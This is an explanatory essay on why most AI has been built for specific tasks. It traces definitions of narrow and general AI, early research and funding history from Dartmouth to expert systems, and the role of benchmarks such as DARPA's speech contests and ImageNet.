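# Why most AI is built for specific problems, and whether commercial and academic incentives favour narrow AI

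## What makes an AI system narrow or general?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or playing chess. A *narrow system* does one such task, or a small family of them. A *general-purpose model* does many, because its developers trained it on a broad body of data rather than on examples of a single task. Much of the literature calls this a "foundation model".

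For most of the field's history, nearly all AI in practical use was narrow. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, usually meaning a machine at least as capable as a person at most tasks), wrote in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that no serious researcher had claimed otherwise until very recently. Since about 2020, a few companies have built general-purpose models at great expense and made them available to hundreds of millions of people, while other firms have continued to build and buy AI for particular jobs.

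People use "narrow" to describe what developers trained an AI system to do, what it can do, or what somebody bought it for. A system can be narrow in one of these respects and very broad in another. Why the field worked on one problem at a time for so long, and whether money and academic credit still encourage this, therefore depends a good deal on which meaning is intended.

### Objective, ability and use

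Modern AI systems are mostly large collections of adjustable numbers. To train one, a computer runs it on an example, measures how bad the result is, and changes the numbers slightly to improve the result. It then repeats this with more examples, often many millions of times. The *objective* is the quantity this process increases or decreases. Often it is an error, such as the gap between a predicted house price and the real one. In a game it may be a reward, with one point for a win and nothing for a loss.

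*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that grades AI systems by level, defines generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". Its table of examples, which dates from September 2023, lists ChatGPT as "general" at roughly the standard of an unskilled person. At the standard of the median skilled adult, it lists the best language models of that year as "narrow" systems that could manage short essays and simple programs. The same model can therefore be general at one standard and narrow at a higher one, so calling a system general means little without naming the standard.

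Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) focuses less on the number of tasks a system can do than on how it copes with situations that neither it nor its developers have met before. An image classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs in new pictures has only what he calls local generalisation, since the new pictures resemble the old ones. A car that could drive itself anywhere would have broad generalisation, because it would have to handle situations nobody planned for. Morris and colleagues would call the same car "narrow", because driving is one clearly scoped job. Both descriptions are reasonable, and there is still no agreed test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Google researchers, proposes a new taxonomy of cognitive abilities for this purpose. For questions about incentives, the number of tasks is the more useful measure, since it bears directly on how many jobs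 one system can take on.

*Use* is what people do with a system once they have it. A bank can use a general-purpose model only for complaint letters without changing the model's objective or abilities. The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act make the same distinction. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), the guidelines treat a system's objectives as internal to it and its intended purpose as external, including the setting in which someone will deploy it. The two can differ, according to another law firm's summary, CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*.

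Many writers call narrow systems "weak AI", but the philosopher John Searle used the term differently in 1980. He defined "strong AI" as the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things, and "weak AI" as the more modest view that programs are useful for studying minds. His distinction does not depend on how many tasks a system can do, since a system could do every job in the economy and still be weak AI by his standard.

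### A spam filter and a language model

To make a spam filter, people label a large number of messages as spam or not spam. The filter takes in a message and outputs one number, $p$, the probability that the message is spam. A common penalty is $-\log p$ for a message that was spam and $-\log(1-p)$ for one that was not. This penalty is about 0.1 if the filter gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if that probability is 0.01. Training lowers the average penalty over all the labelled messages. The trained filter may sort mail very well, but it cannot summarise a message or draft a reply, because its only output is $p$.

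A language model takes in a stretch of text and puts out a probability for every possible next piece, a piece being a word or part of a word. The error in the main stage of its training is

$$-\log p(\text{the piece that actually came next})$$

which is the same formula. The filter divides its probability between two labels and the language model divides its probability among tens of thousands of pieces or more. Nobody has to label anything for the language model, because the text itself supplies the right answer. But its objective is no vaguer than the filter's. It is a single number that a computer can work out exactly.

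Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They observed that GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion adjustable numbers, did a passable job on a wide range of tasks, many of which nobody had explicitly trained it to do.

How general a system becomes plausibly depends on what it must learn to reduce its error. A spam filter improves by learning what separates spam from other mail, such as suspicious links and odd senders. Once it has learned that, learning French would not help. Text from the whole web, by contrast, contains sums, court judgments, computer programs, and French sentences with English translations underneath. A model that can add will predict the figure after an equals sign better than one that cannot, so training that lowers prediction error will tend to produce some ability to add, and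 likewise to translate and program. This rough explanation is not enough to predict which abilities will appear or how reliable they will be.

The training data seem to matter as much as the objective. A model trained to predict the next piece of text will be narrow if its only data are parking tickets. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper, identifies two features that a regulator could use to distinguish foundation models from narrow ones: the breadth of the training data and the range of tasks the model suits. Weather records are narrow by the first measure and a large crawl of the web is broad, though the paper concedes that breadth is hard to define precisely.

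A system that optimises a defined objective need not be narrow, although for decades the two went together. Chollet, then at Google, suggested in 2019 that AI had succeeded only with task-specific systems, perhaps because only in a narrow setting could researchers define their goal precisely enough and measure progress towards it. Text prediction has a precise goal and easily measured progress, yet it produces a broad system. To make a chat assistant, developers train a language model further to produce answers that people rate highly. Those ratings are also a defined objective, and the system remains broad.

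Chollet's paper also offers a possible reply. He argues that developers can "buy" skill at any given task with enough data or built-in knowledge, so high scores may hide how badly a system copes with something new. On this view, a language model might be only a huge collection of separate skills. This is a serious objection to calling the model intelligent, but a much weaker objection to calling it broad, because a customer can still use the same system to translate a letter and repair a spreadsheet, however it acquired those skills.

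### Transfer and fine-tuning

*Transfer* is the use of what a system learned on one task, or from one body of data, to do better on another. For a long time AI systems showed very little of it. Shadbolt (2022), in *From So Simple a Beginning*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining between 100 and 200 million positions a second. Applying that achievement to another task proved much harder. IBM's Watson seemed more promising because it beat the best human players at *Jeopardy*, a general-knowledge quiz show, in 2011. IBM then took Watson into medicine, but by Shadbolt's account this produced a set of assistants for routine tasks rather than anything like an accomplished physician.

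Goertzel describes narrow AI as generally needing a person to reprogram or reconfigure it when the context or required behaviour changes even a little. This lack of transfer costs money, because someone has to pay for that work each time.

Developers can produce transfer deliberately by *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of data. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) notes that a limited amount of labelled data can be enough to adapt a foundation model to a particular task, and that such models can also do a variety of tasks without any change to their parameters. If the extra data come from one field, such as medicine or finance, the result is a *specialised model*.

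The spam filter is a less clear example of narrow AI now that an engineer could fine-tune a language model on the labelled mail to output a single probability. The product would do the same narrow job as the old filter, but most of the training behind it would have gone into a general-purpose model. Whether this is a sensible way to filter mail depends largely on what it costs to run.

### Autonomy

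*Autonomy* is how far a system can act without direction from people. Some writers use "tool AI" for systems with little autonomy, which give information or advice and leave action to people. Agents have more autonomy and take a series of actions towards a goal with little human input. Autonomy is easily confused with generality, but a tool can be general. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a campaign essay in favour of tool AI, counts general-purpose AI among the ingredients of a good tool.

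Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI systems separately on autonomy and generality, each from 0 to 5. They adapted the autonomy scale from one engineers use for self-driving cars. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, scores 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. A Waymo driverless taxi scores 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, answering questions in a chat window, scores 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. It is the most general of the three but the least autonomous, so autonomy does not simply follow from generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later language model that could operate a web browser and other software, also scores 3 for generality, but it scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 for autonomy, at 3.

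These are two authors' judgements about four systems. The driverless taxi is hard to dismiss as an example of a narrow system acting independently, because it does one job on public roads with nobody at the wheel. The board game example is more open to objection, since independence may be easy to achieve inside a game.

Capability and autonomy are independent in the sense that a developer can choose a low setting on one scale and a high setting on the other. Morris and colleagues still expect the two to rise together in practice, with full autonomy likely only for the most capable general systems. In their view, progress in capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy without determining them. The AI Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition*, also treats autonomy as a separate element, mentioning "varying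 levels of autonomy" apart from "explicit or implicit objectives".

### Where familiar systems fall

| System | Training objective | What it can do | What people use it for | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Judge positions accurately, so as to win games | Chess | Matches, practice, analysis | Chooses every move in a match; only advises in analysis |
| Fraud detector | Low error on past payments labelled honest or fraudulent | Scoring similar payments | Screening payments at a bank or card company | Blocks payments unaided, or flags them for a clerk |
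| AlphaFold | Low error against known protein structures | Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence | Biology and drug research | Very little; scientists decide what to do with a prediction |
| Chat assistant | Low error on the next piece of text, then high ratings for its answers | A wide range of tasks in language, programming and reasoning | Almost anything | Answers when asked; does more if developers connect it to other software |
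| Chat assistant sold for legal work | The same, perhaps with fine-tuning on legal text | Much the same as the chat assistant | Legal work only | Usually drafts for a lawyer to check |

A narrow AI system can be highly capable. Morris and colleagues put the chess engine Stockfish and AlphaFold at their top level, "superhuman", while rating the general chatbots of 2023 at the lowest level that still counts as AI. A system's autonomy depends mostly on how it is used. The same fraud detector can refuse a payment at one bank and send a note to a clerk at another.

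The legal assistant is hard to classify, and it is a commercially important case. Its vendor may instruct it to decline anything outside the law, so a lawyer who asks it for a recipe may be refused, but the underlying model could very probably write one. The assistant is narrow in its use and in hardly any other respect. A market survey that counted "narrow AI products" would group it with the fraud detector, and readers would learn almost nothing from the count about how either product was built.

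This confusion mattered less when nearly all narrow products contained narrow systems. In the spring of 2022 Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, could still write that AI systems "remain singular task-achieving architectures", and he thought AGI was unlikely to arrive soon. GPT-3 was already an exception, since the same essay describes it as adaptable to a wide range of tasks. In late 2026 his description still fits many working systems, such as fraud detectors, but not the field's leading products, which are general-purpose models that converse, translate and write programs. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, though Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that even the companies selling agents define the word differently.

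Asking whether incentives favour narrow AI is too coarse, because different incentives can affect a system's objectives, capabilities and autonomy. A more precise question is which of these each incentive affects, and in which direction. A reviewer who rewards better scores on a standard test influences which objectives researchers choose. A company that wants to spread the cost of one training run over millions of customers has a reason to widen what its model can do, even if each customer wants it for a single job. A hospital that requires a doctor's signature limits the model's autonomy, whatever it could do unsupervised. All of these pressures can act on the same product at once, and they can push in different directions.

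## Why did early AI researchers turn from general intelligence to specific problems?

The founders of AI set out to build general intelligence, and for more than a decade funders paid for the attempt without asking for a product. The researchers turned to specific problems mainly because their general methods failed when the problems grew large. Later changes in what governments and companies would pay for kept most of the field working on narrow AI.

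### General methods and open-ended money

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that would use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a single summer. The proposal gave the field its name, and McCarthy and Minsky later founded leading AI laboratories at Stanford and MIT.

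The proposal had no customer or particular task in view. It described the main obstacle as writing good enough programs, not the capacity of the machines. It also said that trying every possible answer in order can solve a well-defined problem but is inefficient, and this inefficiency turned out to be much more serious than the proposal suggested.

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. They wanted to separate the method of solving problems from the facts about any particular problem. A user described the starting position, the goal, the permitted moves and the kinds of difference each move tended to reduce. GPS compared the current position with the goal, picked a difference between them and looked for a move to reduce it. If something blocked that move, GPS made clearing the obstacle a smaller goal and applied the same method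 to it. Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis. GPS could use it to prove simple theorems in logic and work out how to get three missionaries and three cannibals safely across a river.

Means-ends analysis failed on larger problems because the number of possible sequences of steps grows exponentially with the length of the solution. If each step offers $b$ choices and the solution takes $d$ steps, there are $b^d$ possible sequences. With ten choices and five steps there are 100,000, which is manageable. With twenty steps there are $10^{20}$, and a computer that checks a million sequences a second would need about three million years. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time. Researchers call this the *combinatorial explosion*. Means-ends analysis reduces the search by ignoring moves that do not seem to help, but in a large problem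 many useless moves seem to help, and some good solutions involve moving away from the goal for a while.

Knowledge of the particular problem helps much more. If an expert can rule out eight of the ten choices at every step, twenty steps leave only $2^{20}$ sequences, about a million, and the same computer finishes in a second. But the knowledge that rules out bad moves in chess doesn't help in chemistry.

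At first, the researchers did not lose their funding over any of this. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the Dartmouth meeting, and in the 1960s the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US defence department, became the field's main funder. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than everyone else combined, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM. MIT and Stanford received the largest share, without formally competing for it or committing to deliver anything specific. Expectations were high, and in 1960 Simon predicted that in much less than 25 years it would be technically possible for machines to replace people in every function of an organisation.

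Researchers started to narrow their problems while this money was still easy to get. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a later column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh dates the change to the late 1960s and the 1970s, when researchers moved from seeking powerful reasoning methods to studying how to represent knowledge. At Stanford, Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg built Dendral, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. At MIT, Minsky's students worked on "microworlds", imaginary settings simple enough for a program to search. The most famous result was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis. It could hold a typed conversation in English about coloured blocks on a table and follow instructions to stack them. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the published conversation, and that the program never worked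 reliably even within its small world.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months on it. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), a study based on Lighthill's papers, records an expenses estimate for thirty-nine days' work.

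The council published his survey with replies from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided the field into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation:** machines for particular industrial, military or scientific purposes, such as reading printed characters.
- **B, building robots:** machines that imitate human abilities, such as everyday problem solving or coordinating hand and eye, without doing a useful job. Lighthill also called this the "bridge" between the other two.
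- **C, computer-based study of the central nervous system:** computer models of the brain and of human psychology.

Lighthill placed the pursuit of general intelligence under "building robots", his category for work bridging automation and brain research. He reported respectable if disappointing progress in those two fields, but very little in the bridge between them. The programs that worked did so because their programmers had put in a great deal of detailed knowledge about one subject, and Dendral was his best example. The leading chess programs played at the standard of an English county club player, which he credited mostly to the human expertise in the formula they used to judge positions. A program with general problem-solving ability seemed to him "as remote as ever".

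He also compared AI with the high standard set by ordinary engineering. A British firm had used conventional control theory to build an automatic landing system for aircraft, and had convinced the regulator that it would fail less than once in ten million times. He expected that over the next 25 years the successful parts of AI would join the fields that used them, and the bridge work would lose its prestige and then its funding.

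Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied in the same volume that the "B" should stand for basic research. He argued that this research had its own clear aim, to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, and that the other two categories could hardly flourish without it. McCarthy similarly complained in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill's scheme had no place for the study of problem solving itself, apart from any application or how brains do it, which McCarthy thought was the field's main scientific business.

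McCarthy also argued that the aircraft landing system worked because radio signals gave the aeroplane's exact position over a straight, empty runway, whereas an aeroplane would need AI to land on an unprepared dirt strip that might have cows on it. The engineers had succeeded partly by making the problem narrow.

The two men mostly agreed, though, about whether general methods worked. McCarthy listed GPS among several schemes whose inventors had believed that any problem would fit them, and had published predictions based on that belief. "Regrettably they were mistaken," he wrote. He still thought that somebody would probably find an adequate general scheme, and he asked future inventors to be more cautious about their hopes.

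Lighthill's technical forecasts were right about general systems but much too pessimistic about some narrow ones. He reported the prevailing view that highly general learning systems would not arrive in the twentieth century, and they did not. But he also described handwriting recognition as completely out of reach, and by the 1990s banks had machines that read handwritten cheques.

The survey had a large effect in Britain. An overview published with the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence in AI" among senior academics and at the council, which lasted almost a decade. Research continued on a smaller scale. The next major effort grew out of a 1982 meeting and became part of the Alvey Programme, a government computing initiative, under the heading "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". That name avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and emphasised knowledge.

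There is reason to doubt that Lighthill's opinion was independent. Agar shows that the council steered him before he began, and that throughout his career he believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council seems to have been worried about costs. Haigh goes further, writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important in the country. This is good evidence that the funder wanted a narrower programme. Lighthill could still have been right about the state of general methods, since McCarthy, who had every reason to defend them, conceded much the same.

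### ARPA changes its terms

American funding changed at about the same time, for a reason that had little to do with AI. During the Vietnam War, members of Congress worried that the military had too much power over university research. According to Haigh, they passed a law in 1973 that barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose, though other accounts trace the policy to the Mansfield Amendment of 1969. ARPA added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA, and put more conditions on its grants. Laboratories it had once funded to study intelligence now had to explain how their work would benefit the armed forces.

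In 1983 DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which it sold to Congress by promising direct military applications. The planned test case was a self-driving vehicle. DARPA gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987, though Haigh notes that related work at Carnegie Mellon became an important foundation for later self-driving research.

Haigh disputes the many histories that describe 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter", when funding and interest collapsed. The main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973, when the Lighthill report came out, to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. He suspects that the cuts fell mainly on a few famous laboratories, whose staff later wrote the memoirs. The membership figures are convincing evidence that AI did not shrink in the 1970s. They are much weaker evidence of what the new members worked on, and the field could have narrowed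 even as it grew.

### XCON and the first commercial boom

An *expert system* is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists in one subject. XCON, originally called R1, was the best-known commercial example. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers in a huge number of combinations, so someone had to check that each order included the right cables, cabinets and drives, and that everything would fit together. DEC first tried to write a conventional program for this and failed, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. DEC then asked John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon to build an AI system instead.

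To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviews specialists and writes down what they do as rules of the form "if these things are true, do this". The engineer runs the rules on test cases, traces each mistake back to the rules that caused it, and asks the specialists what to change. XCON's first release had 480 rules. University of Auckland course notes illustrate the "mind-numbing triviality" of the decisions with a rule about whether a certain disc drive can go in a certain cabinet.

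XCON put the facts about an order into a working memory. It then looked for a rule whose conditions matched those facts and carried out the rule's instruction, such as adding a missing part to the order. This changed the facts so that another rule matched, and the process repeated until the design was complete. McDermott writes in *The Formative Years* that a typical VAX had about 90 components, and that the program's rules contained enough knowledge about them for it to need very little search. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the rules prevented the explosion by reducing $b$ to nearly one.

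DEC's factories used the program regularly from January 1980. According to a Middlesex University course page, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent, and it saved $25 million a year. Haigh and the University of Auckland notes both attribute the better-known figure of $40 million a year to DEC, which sold computers and stood to benefit from the publicity. Haigh's figure also includes a second, related system. The Auckland notes describe the saving as the cost of mistakes avoided, so the many millions that DEC spent on the system would have to be subtracted to get the net saving.

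Even so, the case for XCON looks sound. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If, for illustration, each employee cost $100,000 a year, the total would be about $6 million, well below either estimate of the saving.

Few other companies had a problem this valuable. They formed AI groups and bought the software, then had to hire new experts to maintain systems meant to replace scarce ones, at wages the boom had raised. Every new product or procedure required new rules, which the systems could not learn for themselves. Expert systems were also brittle. They had only their rules to work from, so they could make absurd mistakes in unusual cases where a human clerk could use common sense. The makers of specialised computers for AI programs suffered as well, because by 1987 cheaper general-purpose workstations could do the same work.

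A second AI winter followed in the late 1980s, and hardly anyone disputes that this one happened. In 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who built XCON) had described almost exactly this outcome as a worst case, including researchers renaming their projects to avoid the word AI.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also began as doubtful ideas in university and company laboratories and reached the market at about the same time. Database companies such as Oracle sold a product that nearly every large business could use. The reasoning part of an expert system was reusable too. Feigenbaum's group removed the medical rules from Mycin, a program for diagnosing blood infections, and kept the rest as a "shell" called Emycin that could be used for other subjects. But the shell was worth little without knowledge of a particular subject, and each customer had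 to pay for that knowledge separately.

Elaine Rich wrote in her 1983 textbook that one of the few firm results of AI's first twenty years was "that intelligence requires knowledge". Feigenbaum maintained that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. Both claims encouraged researchers to work on one profession at a time, since a few hundred rules might cover blood infections but not everything a doctor knows about the world.

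One large project, Doug Lenat's Cyc, did try to cover everything. Lenat wanted to write down enough everyday knowledge for a program to learn the rest by reading, which he thought would take about 2,000 person-years. According to Haigh, an industrial consortium gave him 400 researchers and more than $500 million, starting in 1983. Cyc has grown to 30 million rules and a company still licenses it, but it never became able to teach itself.

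### Checkable results, and the people who objected

After the boom, DARPA moved its computing money towards high-performance numerical computing. Many researchers began to call their work machine learning or pattern recognition instead of AI. They chose problems whose answers an outsider could check, such as recognising a spoken word or a handwritten digit, and DARPA's contests in speech and translation rewarded that choice.

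In 1972 Lighthill noticed that computer manufacturers wanted a spectacular win over a strong human chess player because it would help sell machines. IBM got one in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

Some of the founders of AI disliked this turn to specific problems. In 1974 McCarthy complained of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which researchers publish the fact that a computer has done something new without explaining how it did it. He thought chess was a useful test subject for AI, as fruit flies are for genetics. But after Deep Blue's win he compared computer chess to what genetics would have become if geneticists had spent their careers breeding fruit flies for racing. Minsky told an audience in 2003 that AI had been "brain-dead" since the 1970s.

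Nils Nilsson, who had worked on early robots and later led computer science at Stanford, made the most practical proposal. In "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" (2005), he argued that human-level AI would be able to do most of the jobs people do for pay, and suggested measuring progress by the share of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. With this "employment test", he tried to give research on general intelligence a checkable result of its own.

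One could try to pass such a test by building thousands of separate systems. Nilsson preferred a single system with a modest set of built-in abilities that people could then teach to do any job, as an employer trains a new recruit. His lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), quote the mathematician Alan Turing making a similar point about computer hardware, that one universal machine makes it unnecessary to build a different machine for every job. But a universal computer still needs a program for each job, and nobody in 2005 knew how to build a machine that could learn every job.

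Other dissenters wanted a new name because "artificial intelligence" had come to mean programs for specific tasks, such as filtering spam and playing chess. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology. A few years later Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently suggested it to Ben Goertzel as a book title. Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin published *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2007, using the word "general" to criticise the rest of the field's focus on specific problems.

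### Incentives or difficulty?

The order of events suggests that the difficulty of general intelligence drove researchers to specific problems before incentives did. GPS failed on large problems, and researchers moved to Dendral and SHRDLU at a time when ARPA was funding research with almost no conditions, so nobody was forcing them to specialise. Later work in the theory of computation supported their experience, since many of AI's central problems have no known method that stays fast on every large case. Cyc is further evidence that difficulty mattered, since it fell short of its openly general aim despite generous funding.

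The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) supports this view. He thinks that the goal of human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to AI for its first sixty years, and that their lack of success shows only how hard the goal is. Nilsson, in *Routes to the Summit*, similarly compares the goal to an unconquered mountain. Both men spent their careers in the field and might be expected to speak well of their colleagues' ambition, but the early proposals and predictions support their account.

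Incentives had more influence on what happened next. The British council steered its reviewer towards practical work, Congress required military relevance, and companies paid for systems that saved them money within a few years. A researcher who still wanted to work on general intelligence in 1990 had few places to apply. Money also affected which narrow problems people chose, as with DARPA's vehicle and the chess programs.

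The effect of incentives is hardest to judge for neural networks, the approach behind today's general-purpose models. They fell out of favour in AI for years from around 1970. Haigh notes that Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, never mentioned them in his standard textbook, and that Rich dismissed them in two sentences in hers. Even with better incentives, researchers were very unlikely to have built general systems decades earlier, because their computers were too slow. Training GPT-3 took roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, and a VAX, at perhaps a hundred thousand a second, would have needed about 100 billion years. More generous funding might have improved the theory and trained more people in it, but it could not have bought computers fast enough to train such a model.

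## How does academic research reward work on defined tasks?

For decades, the surest way to publish a paper in machine learning has been to beat the best existing score on a standard test. Such a test, called a *benchmark*, combines a fixed task, shared data and an agreed way of scoring. DARPA, which had paid for much of the open-ended AI research of the 1960s, introduced benchmarks to speech recognition in the mid-1980s, and most of the field later adopted them. Benchmarks give researchers a strong reason to work on defined tasks, but they do not always lead to narrow systems. Competition on benchmarks later helped to establish the large neural networks behind today's general-purpose models.

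### The common task method

The *common task method* organises research around one shared test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe its four components, and use MNIST, a famous collection of handwritten digits, as an example:

1. The organisers choose something to predict. For MNIST, it is which digit, from 0 to 9, appears in a small grey image.
2. They collect examples with the correct answers and split them in two. Competitors train their programs on one part, and the other part is for testing.
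3. They agree on a score, which for MNIST is the share of test images that a program identifies correctly.
4. They publish a ranking of the programs.

A program could get every training example right by memorising the answers, and it would then be useless on a new image. Testing on separate examples catches this. If there are $n$ test images, the program's measured error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

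where $f$ is the program, $x_i$ is a test image, $y_i$ is the correct digit, and $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

Freiesleben and Zezulka explain when this average is a good estimate of the error on future images. The developers must not have used the test images to build the program, and there must be enough test images, drawn independently and at random from the same source as the future ones. If the true error is $p$, the error measured on $n$ test images typically differs from it by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ by chance. For a program that gets 2 per cent of 10,000 images wrong, this is 0.14 percentage points, so a lead of a full percentage point is almost certainly real.

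In the strictest form of benchmarking, a referee keeps the test answers secret. Machine learning researchers often publish their test sets online instead, where anyone could keep trying ideas until their score improved. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a page from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes benchmarks as a mistake that worked even though it should not have.

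### DARPA's speech contests

Speech recognition had a poor reputation in the early 1980s. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had written in 1969 that it attracted money much as schemes for turning water into petrol do, and funders had mostly avoided it since. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, date the change to 1985, when a DARPA programme manager named Allen Sears proposed a competition in which each team would transcribe recordings it had never heard. The most accurate team would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

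Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987 with two entries. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon entered a system based on hand-written rules. BBN Technologies, a research company, entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learned from recordings which sounds were likely to follow one another. BBN won narrowly. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical approach won decisively. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, said linguists had dismissed this approach as "dumb engineering". The score was a crude measure because it counted mistaken words without regard to whether they mattered to the meaning of the sentence, but the results settled the argument between the two approaches, which years of debate had not done.

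*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) gives much of the credit for shared tests to Fred Jelinek of IBM, who had promoted them since the mid-1980s. With DARPA's money and IBM's data, the tests soon became standard in speech recognition and machine translation. Researchers who had updated their results about twice a year could now test an idea every hour.

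DARPA benefited because its staff could check what they were paying for. According to an official history quoted by Koch and Peterson, earlier programme managers, who often lacked the expertise to assess the research, judged a project partly by how nervous the speaker seemed and how the other grant holders reacted. Counting correctly transcribed words was a much better test. Researchers had less reason to like the new arrangement, and one complained that it was like being back in first grade, but they took part because money was scarce.

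Newcomers benefited because someone else had already paid for the data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, set up a repository at the University of California, Irvine, where anyone could download datasets. A student with an ordinary computer could then compete with a famous laboratory without needing to know anyone there.

This became more important as the field grew. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. The older ones remembered small conferences where everybody knew each other and a researcher could impress the audience with a program that did something no machine had done before. The number of people publishing at the field's main venues grew from 715 in 1980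 to 17,829 in 2022, and strangers needed some way to judge each other's work.

A score makes a reviewer's job easier. The interviewees said that a better benchmark score was the only result reviewers would accept without further justification. One described the immediate goal of a typical paper as getting "another 2%" and the bold entry in the results table. A researcher with an idea that no existing test measures has to show that the idea works, and also invent a test and convince reviewers that the test matters. A defined task is therefore the safer choice for someone who needs several publications to get a job.

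The interviewers found many participants through other participants' recommendations, so the 26 interviews cannot show how common these opinions are. But the group included people at every career stage, about 70 per cent from universities and the rest from industry. Even those who defended benchmarks described much the same incentive.

### ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced ImageNet in 2009. They paid people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to label photographs by the objects in them. An annual contest built on this collection ran from 2010 to 2017 and gave competitors about 1.3 million labelled images. For each new photograph, a program named five of 1,000 possible categories, and it made an error if none of the five was correct.

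| Year | Lowest error in the contest | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Hand-designed image features and a statistical classifier |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Hand-designed image features and a statistical classifier |
| 2012 | 15.3% | Deep neural network (AlexNet) |
| 2013 | 11.2% | Deep neural network |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Deep neural network |
| 2015 | 3.6% | Deep neural network |
| 2016 | 3.0% | Deep neural network |
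| 2017 | 2.3% | Deep neural network |

AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, beat its nearest rival in the 2012 ImageNet competition by more than ten percentage points. With 100,000 test images, chance would account for a gap of roughly a tenth of a point.

Koch and Peterson describe AlexNet, the winning network, as nearly identical in design to LeNet, which Yann LeCun had built in 1989. The main difference was size. Training on graphics chips made for video games let the Toronto team go from LeNet's roughly 10,000 adjustable numbers to 60 million. A reviewer looking for theoretical novelty might have found little to praise, but the improvement in the score was hard to ignore.

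Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, says in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that deep learning once carried a stigma. He thinks that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept it, or might still not have. Nobody can test that claim directly, but the timing fits. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the shift to deep learning, takes 2013 as the first year of the new era, the same year that LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference devoted to deep learning.

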